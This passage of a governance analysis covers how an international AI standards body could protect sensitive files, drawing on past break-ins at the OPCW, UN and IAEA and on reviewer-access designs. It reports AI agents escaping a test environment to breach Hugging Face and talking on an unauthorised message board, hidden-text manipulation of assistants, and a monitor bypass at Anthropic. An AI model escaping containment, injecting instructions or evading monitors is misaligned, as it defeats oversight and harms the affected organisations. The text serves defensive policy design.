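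The next table applies the levels to the kinds of material a standards body might handle. The assignments are judgements based on how much harm disclosure would do and who would want the material.

| Material | Level | What holding it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 5 | Beyond a standards body's means; refuse them |
| Training methods | 4 or 5 | Separate staff for each developer's secrets; refuse them |
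| Security architecture | 4 | Findings only, in an isolated vault, until the developer rebuilds its defences |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | 4 | An isolated store that duty officers can reach at any hour |
| Hazardous test transcripts | 4 | A few samples on an offline computer in a guarded room |
| Secret test questions | 3 | A separate network segment with monitored access |
| Incident reports | 3, then 2 once developers have fixed the flaw | As for test questions |
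| Summary results | 2 | An ordinary, well-run office system |

The fourth level is expensive mainly because of staffing. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or just over five guards if each works 1,700 hours. Keeping two analysts on watch for intrusions around the clock takes a team of ten or eleven. With the six administrators, that makes about 22 people. If each costs €100,000 a year, the total is €2.2 million a year, excluding the building and equipment. In a secretariat of 100, more than one employee in five would work on security.

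A small vault can cost less if the transcripts are on a computer with no network connection, because nobody has to monitor it for remote attacks at night. Staff can lock the room, set the alarm and go home. Vulnerability reports cost more to protect because someone may need them in the middle of the night.

At the fifth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would not let anyone work in more than one of the most secret compartments. A standards body could not apply this rule fully and still have someone compare developers' files, which is another reason to keep the most valuable secrets out of its files.

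### Break-ins at international organisations

States have attacked international organisations repeatedly. The table gives five cases, based mainly on accounts by the organisations and governments involved.

| Target and date | Method | Known loss | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, April 2018 | Russian military intelligence officers parked a car with equipment for attacking Wi-Fi networks next to the headquarters | None from this operation | Dutch military intelligence stopped it; the Netherlands expelled four officers |
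| United Nations offices in Geneva and Vienna, July 2019 | Intruders used a flaw in document-sharing software that the maker had already repaired | Dozens of servers compromised; the UN could not determine the full extent | Staff changed passwords and cleaned the systems; the UN did not announce the breach |
| European Medicines Agency, late 2020 | Intruders got into one of the agency's applications | Documents about Covid-19 medicines and vaccines, some of which appeared online | The agency called in the police and informed affected companies |
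| International Criminal Court, September 2023 | Undisclosed; the court called it an espionage attack | Undisclosed | The court brought in outside experts and strengthened its defences |
| International Criminal Court, June 2025 | Undisclosed; the court called it sophisticated and targeted | Undisclosed | The court said it had contained the attack |

According to the Dutch defence ministry, the four officers had entered the country on diplomatic passports and hidden an antenna in the boot of a hired car. At the time, the OPCW was investigating the Skripal poisoning and the attack in Douma. The officers did not need to enter the building, so its guards and legal inviolability made no difference, and it was the host country's intelligence service that stopped the operation. An American indictment later alleged that the team had planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that analyses samples for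 the OPCW. A standards body's contractors would therefore need the same protection as its headquarters.

In the UN case, the intruders used a software flaw for which the maker had released a fix months earlier. The public learned of the intrusion only in January 2020, when The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, published details from an internal report. A UN spokesperson then said that the offices had decided against disclosure because they could not determine the nature and scope of the incident. Many staff had been told only to change their passwords.

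The European Medicines Agency said that the people who stole its records also altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone could similarly change a model's result from "fail" to "pass" in a standards body's document and circulate the page. If the body digitally signed its final documents, anyone could detect such a change, but the signature would also confirm that the unaltered parts of a leak were genuine.

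Such cases are probably a small part of the total. A good intruder leaves few traces, and the victim may discover the intrusion long after it began. In an unusually frank account of an attack on its servers, the International Committee of the Red Cross said in 2022 that the intruders had been inside for 70 days before anyone noticed. International organisations that do notice an intrusion can often keep quiet, since their immunity exempts them from national laws that require companies to report breaches. Intelligence services that discover a break-in may also stay silent to protect their sources.

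The published cases also leave out the information a new body would most need. The International Criminal Court has not said publicly how either intruder got in, so other organisations cannot check whether they have the same weakness. A standards body could help by committing in its founding rules to publish a technical account of any serious intrusion once it has repaired the flaw.

### AI on the attacker's side

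RAND classifies attackers by how many people and how much money they have, but AI reduces how many people an attack needs. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (March 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. With the same amount of computing, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Using ten times as much computing improved a model's results by up to 59 per cent and required no extra skill from the operator.

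Weeks later, in April, the institute reported a stronger result, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders to notice the attack and respond. A well-monitored organisation should therefore be harder to break into, but many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks at night.

A single criminal who can rent AI models to do the work of several skilled colleagues begins to resemble a syndicate at RAND's level 3, which leaves a body that planned for level 2 attackers underprotected. Developers restrict access to their most dangerous models, but those restrictions can fail. According to the commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release.

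AI may also weaken encryption. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

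For a standards body, the risk depends on how long the information stays sensitive. An incident report decrypted in 2036 will probably not embarrass anyone, while a hazardous transcript may still be dangerous. The newer encryption should help, but it too may prove vulnerable. CBS News reports that Anthropic found a method by which quantum computers could attack some of it, though the threat remains largely hypothetical. Transcripts are therefore safest if they never cross a network, where an eavesdropper could store them to decrypt later.

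#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without a human directing them. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have contained them, so isolation was the first safeguard to fail. Supervision also failed, as METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

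OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report says that the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. A standards body that tested such models itself could find that it had attacked one of its members. It would need to run the tests on a network with no physical connection to outside networks, and to monitor the agents as closely as it monitored for intruders.

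Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions in the attack over about five days, an average of one every 25 seconds. An analyst who needed ten minutes to assess each action would fall behind at once. The body's systems would therefore have to be able to cut off a machine automatically, and staff would have to accept that this will sometimes disconnect a colleague who has done nothing wrong.

Threats of punishment would not stop an attacker like this, because an agent has no career or liberty to lose.

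A standards body's own AI tools could also leak sensitive information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with broad access may show users information they have no right to see. Hidden text in a submitted file could also manipulate an assistant that reads it. Thiergart and colleagues call for screening all external data, but concede that reliably detecting such content is an unsolved research problem. The body should therefore give an assistant access to only one developer's files at a time and no means of sending anything out.

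### Can a small secretariat match a leading developer?

An international standards body cannot match the money and staff that leading AI developers devote to security. A leading developer can employ hundreds of security specialists and pay them far more than an international organisation would. If the Financial Times report is right, even these companies have not secured their models against state attackers.

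A developer is harder to secure than a standards body. It has to serve customers over the internet, its researchers change the software every day, and many of its engineers need some access to the models. The standards body might have a few dozen highly sensitive documents and a handful of people who read them. It can keep the documents in one room with two offline computers and never update the software just for convenience. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger security would require developers to isolate systems and restrict employees' access, which could slow their work. The same restrictions would slow a standards body with a small vault much less.

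The rest of its network would be much less secure, because the secretariat would need e-mail, video calls and shared calendars, and would exchange documents with delegates, some of them careless, from dozens of governments. The body should assume that a capable state can read everything on this network. The main danger is then that staff inadvertently let secrets out of the vault, for example when an assessor summarises a finding in a message to a colleague or puts a diagram on a slide. Staff could avoid this by referring to findings by number in ordinary correspondence, and the body could search its e-mail for phrases that should appear only in the vault.

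An international body must also consider who makes its equipment. Thiergart and colleagues follow an NSA rule that calls for two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers. A standards body should also choose suppliers from different countries, so that no single government could compromise both devices. For decades, American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and read many of the messages its customers sent.

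Choosing who tests the body's defences raises a similar problem. A member state's cyber agency would do the job well, but it would learn exactly how to break in. The body could instead hire private testers from two or three countries and give each only part of the system to test. It would still need governments to warn it about current threats, because they have the best information, but they may not want to share it with all the other members.

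### One vault or many hosts

The body must also decide whether to keep all its files at one site. A single site is easier to guard, and all the money for guards and shielding can go to one building, but it is also a more valuable target. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a single highly secured laboratory, but they also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which they note would bring further trade-offs for security and control.

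These numbers, again invented, illustrate the trade-off. Six developers each provide one file. A central vault has a 2 per cent chance of a break-in each year, and a thief would take all six files. If six smaller hosts hold one file each instead, each host has a 5 per cent chance of a break-in each year, because it has less money for security.

| | Central vault | Six hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one file in a year | 2 per cent | 26 per cent |
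| Chance of losing all six | 2 per cent | About one in 64 million |
| Average number of files lost per year | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The vault loses fewer files on average, but when it fails, all six are lost. With these figures, the vault is the better choice unless losing all six files together would do more than 15 times as much harm as losing one. It probably wouldn't for ordinary incident reports, but it might for security plans, because a thief who can compare all the leading developers can pick the weakest. The figures for six hosts also assume that the break-ins are independent. If every host used the same file server, one flaw could give an attacker all six files, which would remove the main advantage of spreading them.

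The comparison changes if the developers are the hosts, because each already holds its own file. Leaving the file where it is adds almost nothing to the risk, while a copy in the central vault adds another 2 per cent. The body would be less independent, since a developer could delay access or alter the file, but this seems acceptable for weights, full security plans and most transcripts.

Some material has no natural owner, such as the body's own comparison of developers' weaknesses, which exists nowhere else and which no developer should hold. The body could encrypt the comparison and divide the key among five hosts in different countries, so that any three hosts, but no fewer, can open it together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a related technique, multiparty threshold cryptography, among their level 3 controls. If each host has a 5 per cent chance of theft in a year, and again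 assuming that the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three parts that year is about 0.12 per cent. The comparison also remains readable if two hosts are offline or refuse to cooperate.

Dividing the key also has the political advantage of limiting what any one host government can take. A government hosting a central vault could break its promise, search the building and take every file, but one that seized a single part of a divided key would get nothing it could read. Three governments acting together could still open the file, so the body should not give three of the five parts to close allies. It would also need a legal agreement with every host country, and enough trained people in each to guard a device they cannot use.

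## Sharing with member governments

Dividing a key among several hosts limits what one government can seize, but member governments will also receive some files from the body by right. They own the body, and they would have to enforce its standards against their own developers. A government that holds back a profitable model because the body considers it dangerous can reasonably ask to see the body's reasons.

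The secretariat loses control of a document once a member government receives it. Officials may copy it for other ministries, and the intelligence service may ask for a copy. These readers usually haven't signed a secrecy agreement with the standards body, which cannot inspect their computers, discipline them or find out who has read the document.

### What members receive from the OPCW

The OPCW's need-to-know rule has a large exception for its members. Under the policy, each state has an "unquestionable need to know" the information it requires to be sure the others are complying with the convention. The secretariat routinely sends every member the other states' declarations and general reports on verification results. Staff need no further approval to do so, whatever the classification level. A declaration marked Highly Protected can therefore go to all 193 members, and the state that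 wrote it cannot object.

To receive anything else, a state has to show a specific need, such as settling a dispute. The Director-General or one delegated official must approve the request, and any state that supplied the information or is its subject must agree.

Members must protect the information they receive at least as well as their own information of comparable sensitivity, and they may use it only for the purposes of the convention. A state with poor security for its own secrets can therefore follow this rule without adequately protecting what it receives. The Director-General may ask states how they handle the information and may request regular reports, but the secretariat largely has to trust what they say.

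A state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to the suspected site. It may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and is then responsible for ensuring that the observer keeps what they learn confidential. An AI body would face similar requests if one government accused another's developer of hiding a dangerous model. The best-qualified observers would probably come from the accusing state's own developers or security services, the groups the accused developer would least want to see its information.

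If an AI treaty copied the OPCW's exception, governments would argue over what information they need to be sure of each other's compliance. One might be satisfied with a pass or fail for each model, while another might demand the test transcripts. The treaty should settle this with an exhaustive list of what members can see, which might include summary scores, the names of the tests and whether the developer has repaired any faults. Developers would then know before they supplied a file which parts of it every member would see.

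### Iran and the IAEA

The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach the press soon after the agency circulates them. In December 2020, Reuters cited one in reporting that Iran planned to install three more cascades (linked groups) of advanced centrifuges in its underground plant at Natanz. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, promised legal action and said the agency was primarily responsible for protecting such information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

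He set out the complaint in a letter to the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, which the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) reproduces. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee its work, but only as far as necessary. It may publish only summaries, and only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. Iran said the agreed summary was a list of facilities and the types and amounts of nuclear material in "effective kilograms". The reports instead gave amounts in grams and described how facilities were built and run.

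The choice of unit matters because a summary can hide important differences. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Nine kilograms at 20 per cent come to 9 × 0.2², or 0.36 effective kilograms, the same as one kilogram at 60 per cent. Both count as highly enriched uranium, but the second is close to weapons grade. The figure 0.36 would reveal little to a spy, but it would also tell a government little about the risk of a bomb. A single risk score for an AI model would likewise hide differences that matter to member governments.

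Iran also objected to GovAtom, the restricted website on which the agency posts its reports. It said that more than 1,000 people from all the member states could use the site, including some who had left their countries' missions. It asked the agency to send the reports only to Board members. If the accounts were spread evenly over some 170 members, those on the Board would have about 200. At the leak rate assumed earlier, limiting the reports to these readers would reduce the chance of a leak in a year only from over 99 per cent to 63 per cent. They would also include the people with the strongest political reasons to leak, because the Board votes on resolutions against Iran.

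Among its 13 requests, Iran asked the agency to leave detailed results out of its reports, to publish them only with Iran's consent, and to consider setting up a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's. It also asked for an inquiry into a former senior official, whom it named without describing any particular disclosure. The agency circulated the letter "for information" and took no position on the complaint in its covering note.

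Journalists reported what the documents contained, so the leaks clearly happened, but it is not publicly known who passed the documents on. Iran blamed the website and the member states that use it, and had made much the same complaint in 2005. Iran also had a reason to want shorter reports. Its 2015 deal with major powers did not allow the advanced centrifuges at the underground plant, so the other parties to the deal needed the leaked detail as evidence. A developer that had broken a standard would have the same reason to complain about detail.

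Iran has also accused the agency of helping its enemies, a much graver charge. In 2012 the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Fereydoun Abbasi, who had survived an assassination attempt, said that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. In June 2025 Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents, and claimed that the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. Outsiders could not independently authenticate the documents. Grossi has defended the agency's impartiality, and its rules forbid such sharing.

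On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A year later, Asharq Al-Awsat reported, Iran still had not accounted for its enriched uranium or the damaged sites. The bombing explains Iran's lack of cooperation far better than the leaks do, because Iran had complained about leaks for some 20 years while continuing to admit inspectors. But the leaks made it easier for Iran's government to present the inspectors as spies.

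### UNSCOM in Iraq

The evidence that a member state misused the inspectorate is stronger in the case of Iraq. The UN Security Council created the Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so governments lent it experts and the United States flew U-2 surveillance planes for it. Because Iraq was hiding parts of its weapons programmes, UNSCOM also began to intercept Iraqi communications, with help from member states.

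In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used this work to gather intelligence for itself. In March the Post reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's operations for three years, without the UN's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM to collect intelligence, but said the purpose was to find weapons, not to undermine the Iraqi government. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied letting any country use it for spying.

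UNSCOM's own interception is well documented, partly because Scott Ritter, an inspector who helped to run it, later described it in detail. The claim about secret equipment relies more on unnamed officials. But even under the acknowledged arrangement, UNSCOM needed American equipment and analysts to make sense of the recordings, so it could not control what else the Americans did with them.

Iraq had called the American inspectors spies long before the press reports appeared. It expelled them in 1997 and stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in 1998. UNSCOM's inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. The press reports therefore did not cause the breakdown, but they made it very hard to argue that Iraq should readmit UNSCOM. UN weapons inspections did not resume for almost four years.

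The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than experts on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from member states but insisted that UNMOVIC give them none in return. An AI standards body would need the same rule, and would have to apply it to equipment as well as conversations. If a member lent the body software for testing models, that member could learn the results without anyone telling it. The body should therefore run such tools on its own isolated computers and never send the results to the lender for analysis.

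### Laws that stop material at the border

Governments that fear leaks can also stop material from reaching the body. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It issued the order in a private letter, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

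The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns of "deemed exports", since American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A standards body could not avoid such an order by opening an office in Washington or by having its staff use the model remotely.

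The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with it on protocols and standards for future models. This left unresolved whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model at all, a question Ghaffary and Eastland mention. It is also unclear which of a standards body's files such controls would cover. An order on the use of a model would stop the body from testing it, but might not cover a summary of the developer's own tests.

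A government that wants to cooperate can write an exception to its export controls. American export regulations already contain conditional exceptions for certain items sent to the IAEA for safeguards or to the OPCW for inspections. An exception for an AI body would have to cover staff of every nationality. Otherwise, the body would have to restrict who could read each developer's file by nationality and keep a separate list for each.

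US nuclear law offers a compromise between sending sensitive information to an international body and withholding it. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a company may ask the commission not to send particularly sensitive information to the IAEA. The company must identify the passages and give its reasons. If the commission agrees, it chooses a place where the IAEA can examine them. Where the safeguards agreements allow, the commission can also refuse to show the IAEA the information at all.

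A similar clause in Iran's safeguards agreement lets Iran keep sensitive design information on its own premises as long as the agency can examine it there. Two hostile governments have accepted nearly the same arrangement with the same inspectorate, so the United States and China might too.

Chinese developers also face restrictions on what they can share. China's Data Security Law of 2021 extends export controls to some data, and forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A standards body is neither, but a cautious company would probably ask for approval anyway. The revised state secrets law of 2024 adds a category of "work secrets", which are not formally state secrets but could do harm if disclosed. This category is vague, which gives officials another reason to refuse approval.

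### Britain's access to American models

A government can also restrict access without issuing a legal order. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements. It has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access.

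Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed American official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately responded.

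The claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier work. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and Anthropic said the institute had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. American officials may have reviewed those models first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The Indian Express reported that Narayan was confident the testing would continue, but that he told reporters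 a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The reported request lasted only weeks, but frontier developers can release several models in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI together launched three on 22 September alone. An evaluator that gets a model after its release can still find a danger, but users may have already found it.

A standards body with Chinese members should expect longer delays than Britain faced, and President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". The body's treaty could give a developer's home government a fixed period, say 14 days, to review material before the body received it. If the government still refused to share, it would have to tell the council which item it was withholding and why, and the body would record that its assessment was incomplete. This wouldn't force a powerful state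 to share, but it would stop the state from passing off a refusal as an ordinary delay.

### What each remedy costs

The body could limit what governments receive in several ways. The entries in the table are judgements.

| Remedy | What it does | Cost in trust and legitimacy | Problem with the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered membership | Keeps sensitive files from most governments | States in the lower tier have to accept standards based on evidence they cannot see | Both would demand the top tier and could read each other's files |
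| Reading rooms | Let delegates read files without taking copies | States with few experts get less out of them | Each would want its own files to stay on its own territory |
| Findings without the underlying data | Keep methods and transcripts from every government | Everyone has to trust the secretariat | Each may suspect the staff of favouring the other |
| Marked copies | Help investigators to trace a leaked document | A planted or stolen copy could incriminate the wrong state | Either could call the trace a fabrication |
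| Exclusion of rivals | Keeps hostile governments out altogether | Excluded states have little reason to follow the standards | Without China, the body cannot check Chinese developers |

Tiers are easier to defend if they depend on what a state already knows. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, it had drawings of a bomb. The IAEA sealed them in 2004, and they went to the United States, which learned little from them that could help it build a weapon. Similarly, an AI body could show training methods only to governments whose developers already had comparable ones. That would slow the spread of know-how to new countries. It would not resolve the rivalry between the United States and China, because each has strong developers that may know things the other's do not.

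Another arrangement would treat all states equally. Each government would see the full file on its own developers, and all governments would get the same findings about foreign developers. American officials would receive the same information about a Chinese model as Kenyan or Brazilian officials. Smaller states would find this easier to accept than a permanent upper tier, but no government could independently check the secretariat's conclusions about a foreign model.

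A member that doubted a finding could ask for a second opinion from a third-country expert, chosen from a list that both sides had approved in advance. The expert would read the file where it was held and report only whether the evidence supported the finding. The United States and China may struggle to agree on names, and the expert would still need permission under the developer's national law. Still, letting a few experts read the file would be much less risky than giving every member government a copy.

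Marking copies is technically simple. If a report has eight places where either of two wordings would do, the body can produce 256 (2⁸) versions, enough to give each of 193 members its own. But the marks disappear if a journalist describes the report without quoting it, and many leaks from the IAEA are reported this way. Two delegates can also find the differences by comparing their copies. The secretariat must vary only the wording, never the numbers, because otherwise some members would be relying on false evidence.

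Negotiators on a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States used both reading rooms and marked copies. Officials and members of parliament could consult some of the texts only in guarded rooms. In May 2016 Greenpeace published 248 pages of leaked documents. It said the documents it received had been marked so that individual copies could be identified, and that it had retyped them to remove the marks. The restrictions did not prevent the leak, and the secrecy had also drawn political complaints and reduced trust in the negotiators.

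Marking each government's copy differently works better against careless officials than against determined ones. The marks can show which government's copy leaked, and the body would need to know this before suspending that government's access. But a state could steal a rival's copy and publish it to get the rival suspended, so the body should never suspend a government on the evidence of a mark alone.

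Excluding rivals offers the strongest protection against their governments. It might also persuade American developers to share more, at least at first. But the body would then be an alliance that wrote rules for its opponents, and China could set up a competing one with its own standards. Exclusion also would not guarantee a supply of evidence. Britain's institute had no Chinese members, yet it reportedly lost access to new models in September.

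If the United States and China both joined, they would probably insist on reciprocity. The body might release a detailed finding about an American model to China only when it had an equivalent finding about a Chinese model to send to the United States. This would give each country a reason to cooperate, but either could hold up the exchange by delaying its own evidence. Urgent warnings should therefore be exempt. If a model escaped its developer's control and was breaking into other organisations' systems, the body should immediately tell every member what to look for and how to block it, whoever built the model.

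## Reviewing material without taking it away

The United States and Iran can both keep certain sensitive nuclear designs on their own territory and have IAEA inspectors examine them there. A standards body could treat most of a developer's secrets the same way. Its reviewer would examine the material where the developer keeps it and leave with only a finding, for example that a monitoring system missed a third of the test attacks. The body would then hold no copy for a thief to steal or a member government to request.

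The drawback is that the developer under review keeps the evidence. How much this matters depends on the form of review. The table lists four forms, from shallowest to deepest, and its entries are judgements.

| Form of review | What the reviewer can establish | What can leak | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through a controlled interface | What the model does when asked | Hazardous answers, login keys, some details of the model's design | The reviewer keeps the questions and answers; the developer runs the model |
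| Clean room | Whether the files on show support the developer's claims | Whatever readers remember or copy by hand | The developer chooses what goes in and usually checks what comes out |
| On-site inspection | Whether safeguards work as described on the day | Also anything inspectors see or overhear | The developer, apart from what inspectors observe for themselves |
| Embedded assessment | How the developer works over weeks or months, including practices nobody wrote down | Know-how, including secrets unrelated to the review | Both in principle, but the developer usually owns the devices and the building |

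### Queries through a controlled interface

In the shallowest form of review, the reviewer sends the model questions over a network and records the answers, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers already allow this routinely. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The subjects tested for GPT-5 included cyberattacks, laboratory planning and deception.

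The connection can give reviewers more than the model's answers. In their paper on model access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, reviewers see only what the model writes, sometimes including its intermediate reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets reviewers inspect the whole model, including its activations (the values that pass between its layers as it works), and train it further.

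Even black-box access can show what a model would do for a determined criminal, if the developer switches off the model's safeguards for the test. A poor answer is weaker evidence than a dangerous one, because a better question might have produced a dangerous answer.

The reviewer also has to trust that the answers are genuine. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the models being audited. In one experiment, a simulated developer cheated by substituting the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive in catching this, and the layers nearest the input helped most. When the auditors tried to detect lies told by four large language models, access to a single hidden layer accounted for most of the improvement. More queries and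 computing helped more than deeper access when the auditors measured whether a model treated two groups differently.

A standards body could use results like these to request the shallowest access needed to answer each question. It should be cautious about the cheating experiment, which used 1,500 small classifiers far simpler than a frontier model.

Deeper access also reveals more of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Goyal and colleagues write that even ordinary answers can give away training data or help a competitor train its own model. A developer can reduce these risks by limiting the number of queries and closing the connection on a fixed date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research examined the hidden reasoning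 of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models under such a limit. But anyone who steals the reviewer's login keys gets the same access.

Evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects cases in which they had from less than a week to two weeks. Britain's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. If a standards body's tests take a month, its right of access has to start at least a month before release.

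### Clean rooms

A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space where reviewers can examine material but not take it away. Companies use clean rooms when one is considering buying another, because competitors should not see each other's sensitive information before the sale goes through. Similarly, in American patent cases, one side's experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices, as Charnock and colleagues describe in their paper on embedded assessments. The experts leave without copies, and the lawyers log every visit.

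*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* adapts the idea to AI. Generalist auditors would read policies and governance documents through the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators would see model weights, records of dangerous-capability tests and evidence from security incidents only in a clean room. They would work on a virtual desktop, which shows the screen of a remote computer on a separate part of the developer's network. That computer could connect only to approved models. The developer would disable copying and pasting, external drives and screen capture, and would log everything the evaluators did except the passwords they typed. To see the most sensitive items, such as the encryption keys for the weights or the details of a new vulnerability, evaluators would have to go to a guarded room at the developer's headquarters.

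These controls are better at preventing bulk copying than at protecting a short secret. Someone who writes 20 words a minute can copy a 500-word description of a vulnerability in 25 minutes, and a reviewer who opens the virtual desktop at home can photograph the screen. In a guarded room, staff can take away phones and check reviewers' notes before the notes leave the room. Research centres that hold confidential health data already screen researchers' results in this way. If the developer checks the notes, it gets an early look at any criticism. A third party could check them instead, using an agreed list of the kinds of detail that may not leave the room.

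Reviewers in a clean room cannot see what the developer left out. The version of a monitoring system they examine may also differ from the one in use, because developers change their systems constantly. The audit paper recommends chain-of-custody records, which show who has held or altered each item. These records would show whether someone changed a file after it entered the room, but not whether someone changed it beforehand.

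*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. The reviewer would then have to trust the AI and whoever configured it. A standards body could first test the system on files whose contents it already knew, including some with planted problems.

### On-site inspection

Inspectors on the premises can ask to see the working system. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. IAEA inspectors visit agreed points in a nuclear plant, and the state may send someone to accompany them. At an AI developer, an inspector could run a harmless simulated attack to see whether the alarm reaches someone who acts on it, which a written description of the alarm would not establish.

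The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how limited a short visit can be. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the investigators could clarify questions and address weaknesses in earlier drafts.

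The investigators had more material than they could read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, which cost about $400,000. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A standards body using agents this way would need a large computing budget and enough people to check the agents' work.

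Nuclear, medicines and food inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced, which leaves sites less time to hide or fix problems. Unannounced visits are harder at an AI developer, which may need time to vet the visitors, prepare devices and arrange supervision. A standards body could do most of this in advance by clearing a pool of inspectors and leaving sealed equipment at each developer, so that only the date would be a surprise.

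### Embedded assessments

Evaluators who stay longer can learn how a developer's systems fit together, and so where to look for flaws. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so it bypassed the monitors. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The monitors also missed the work of agents started by other agents, a gap Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

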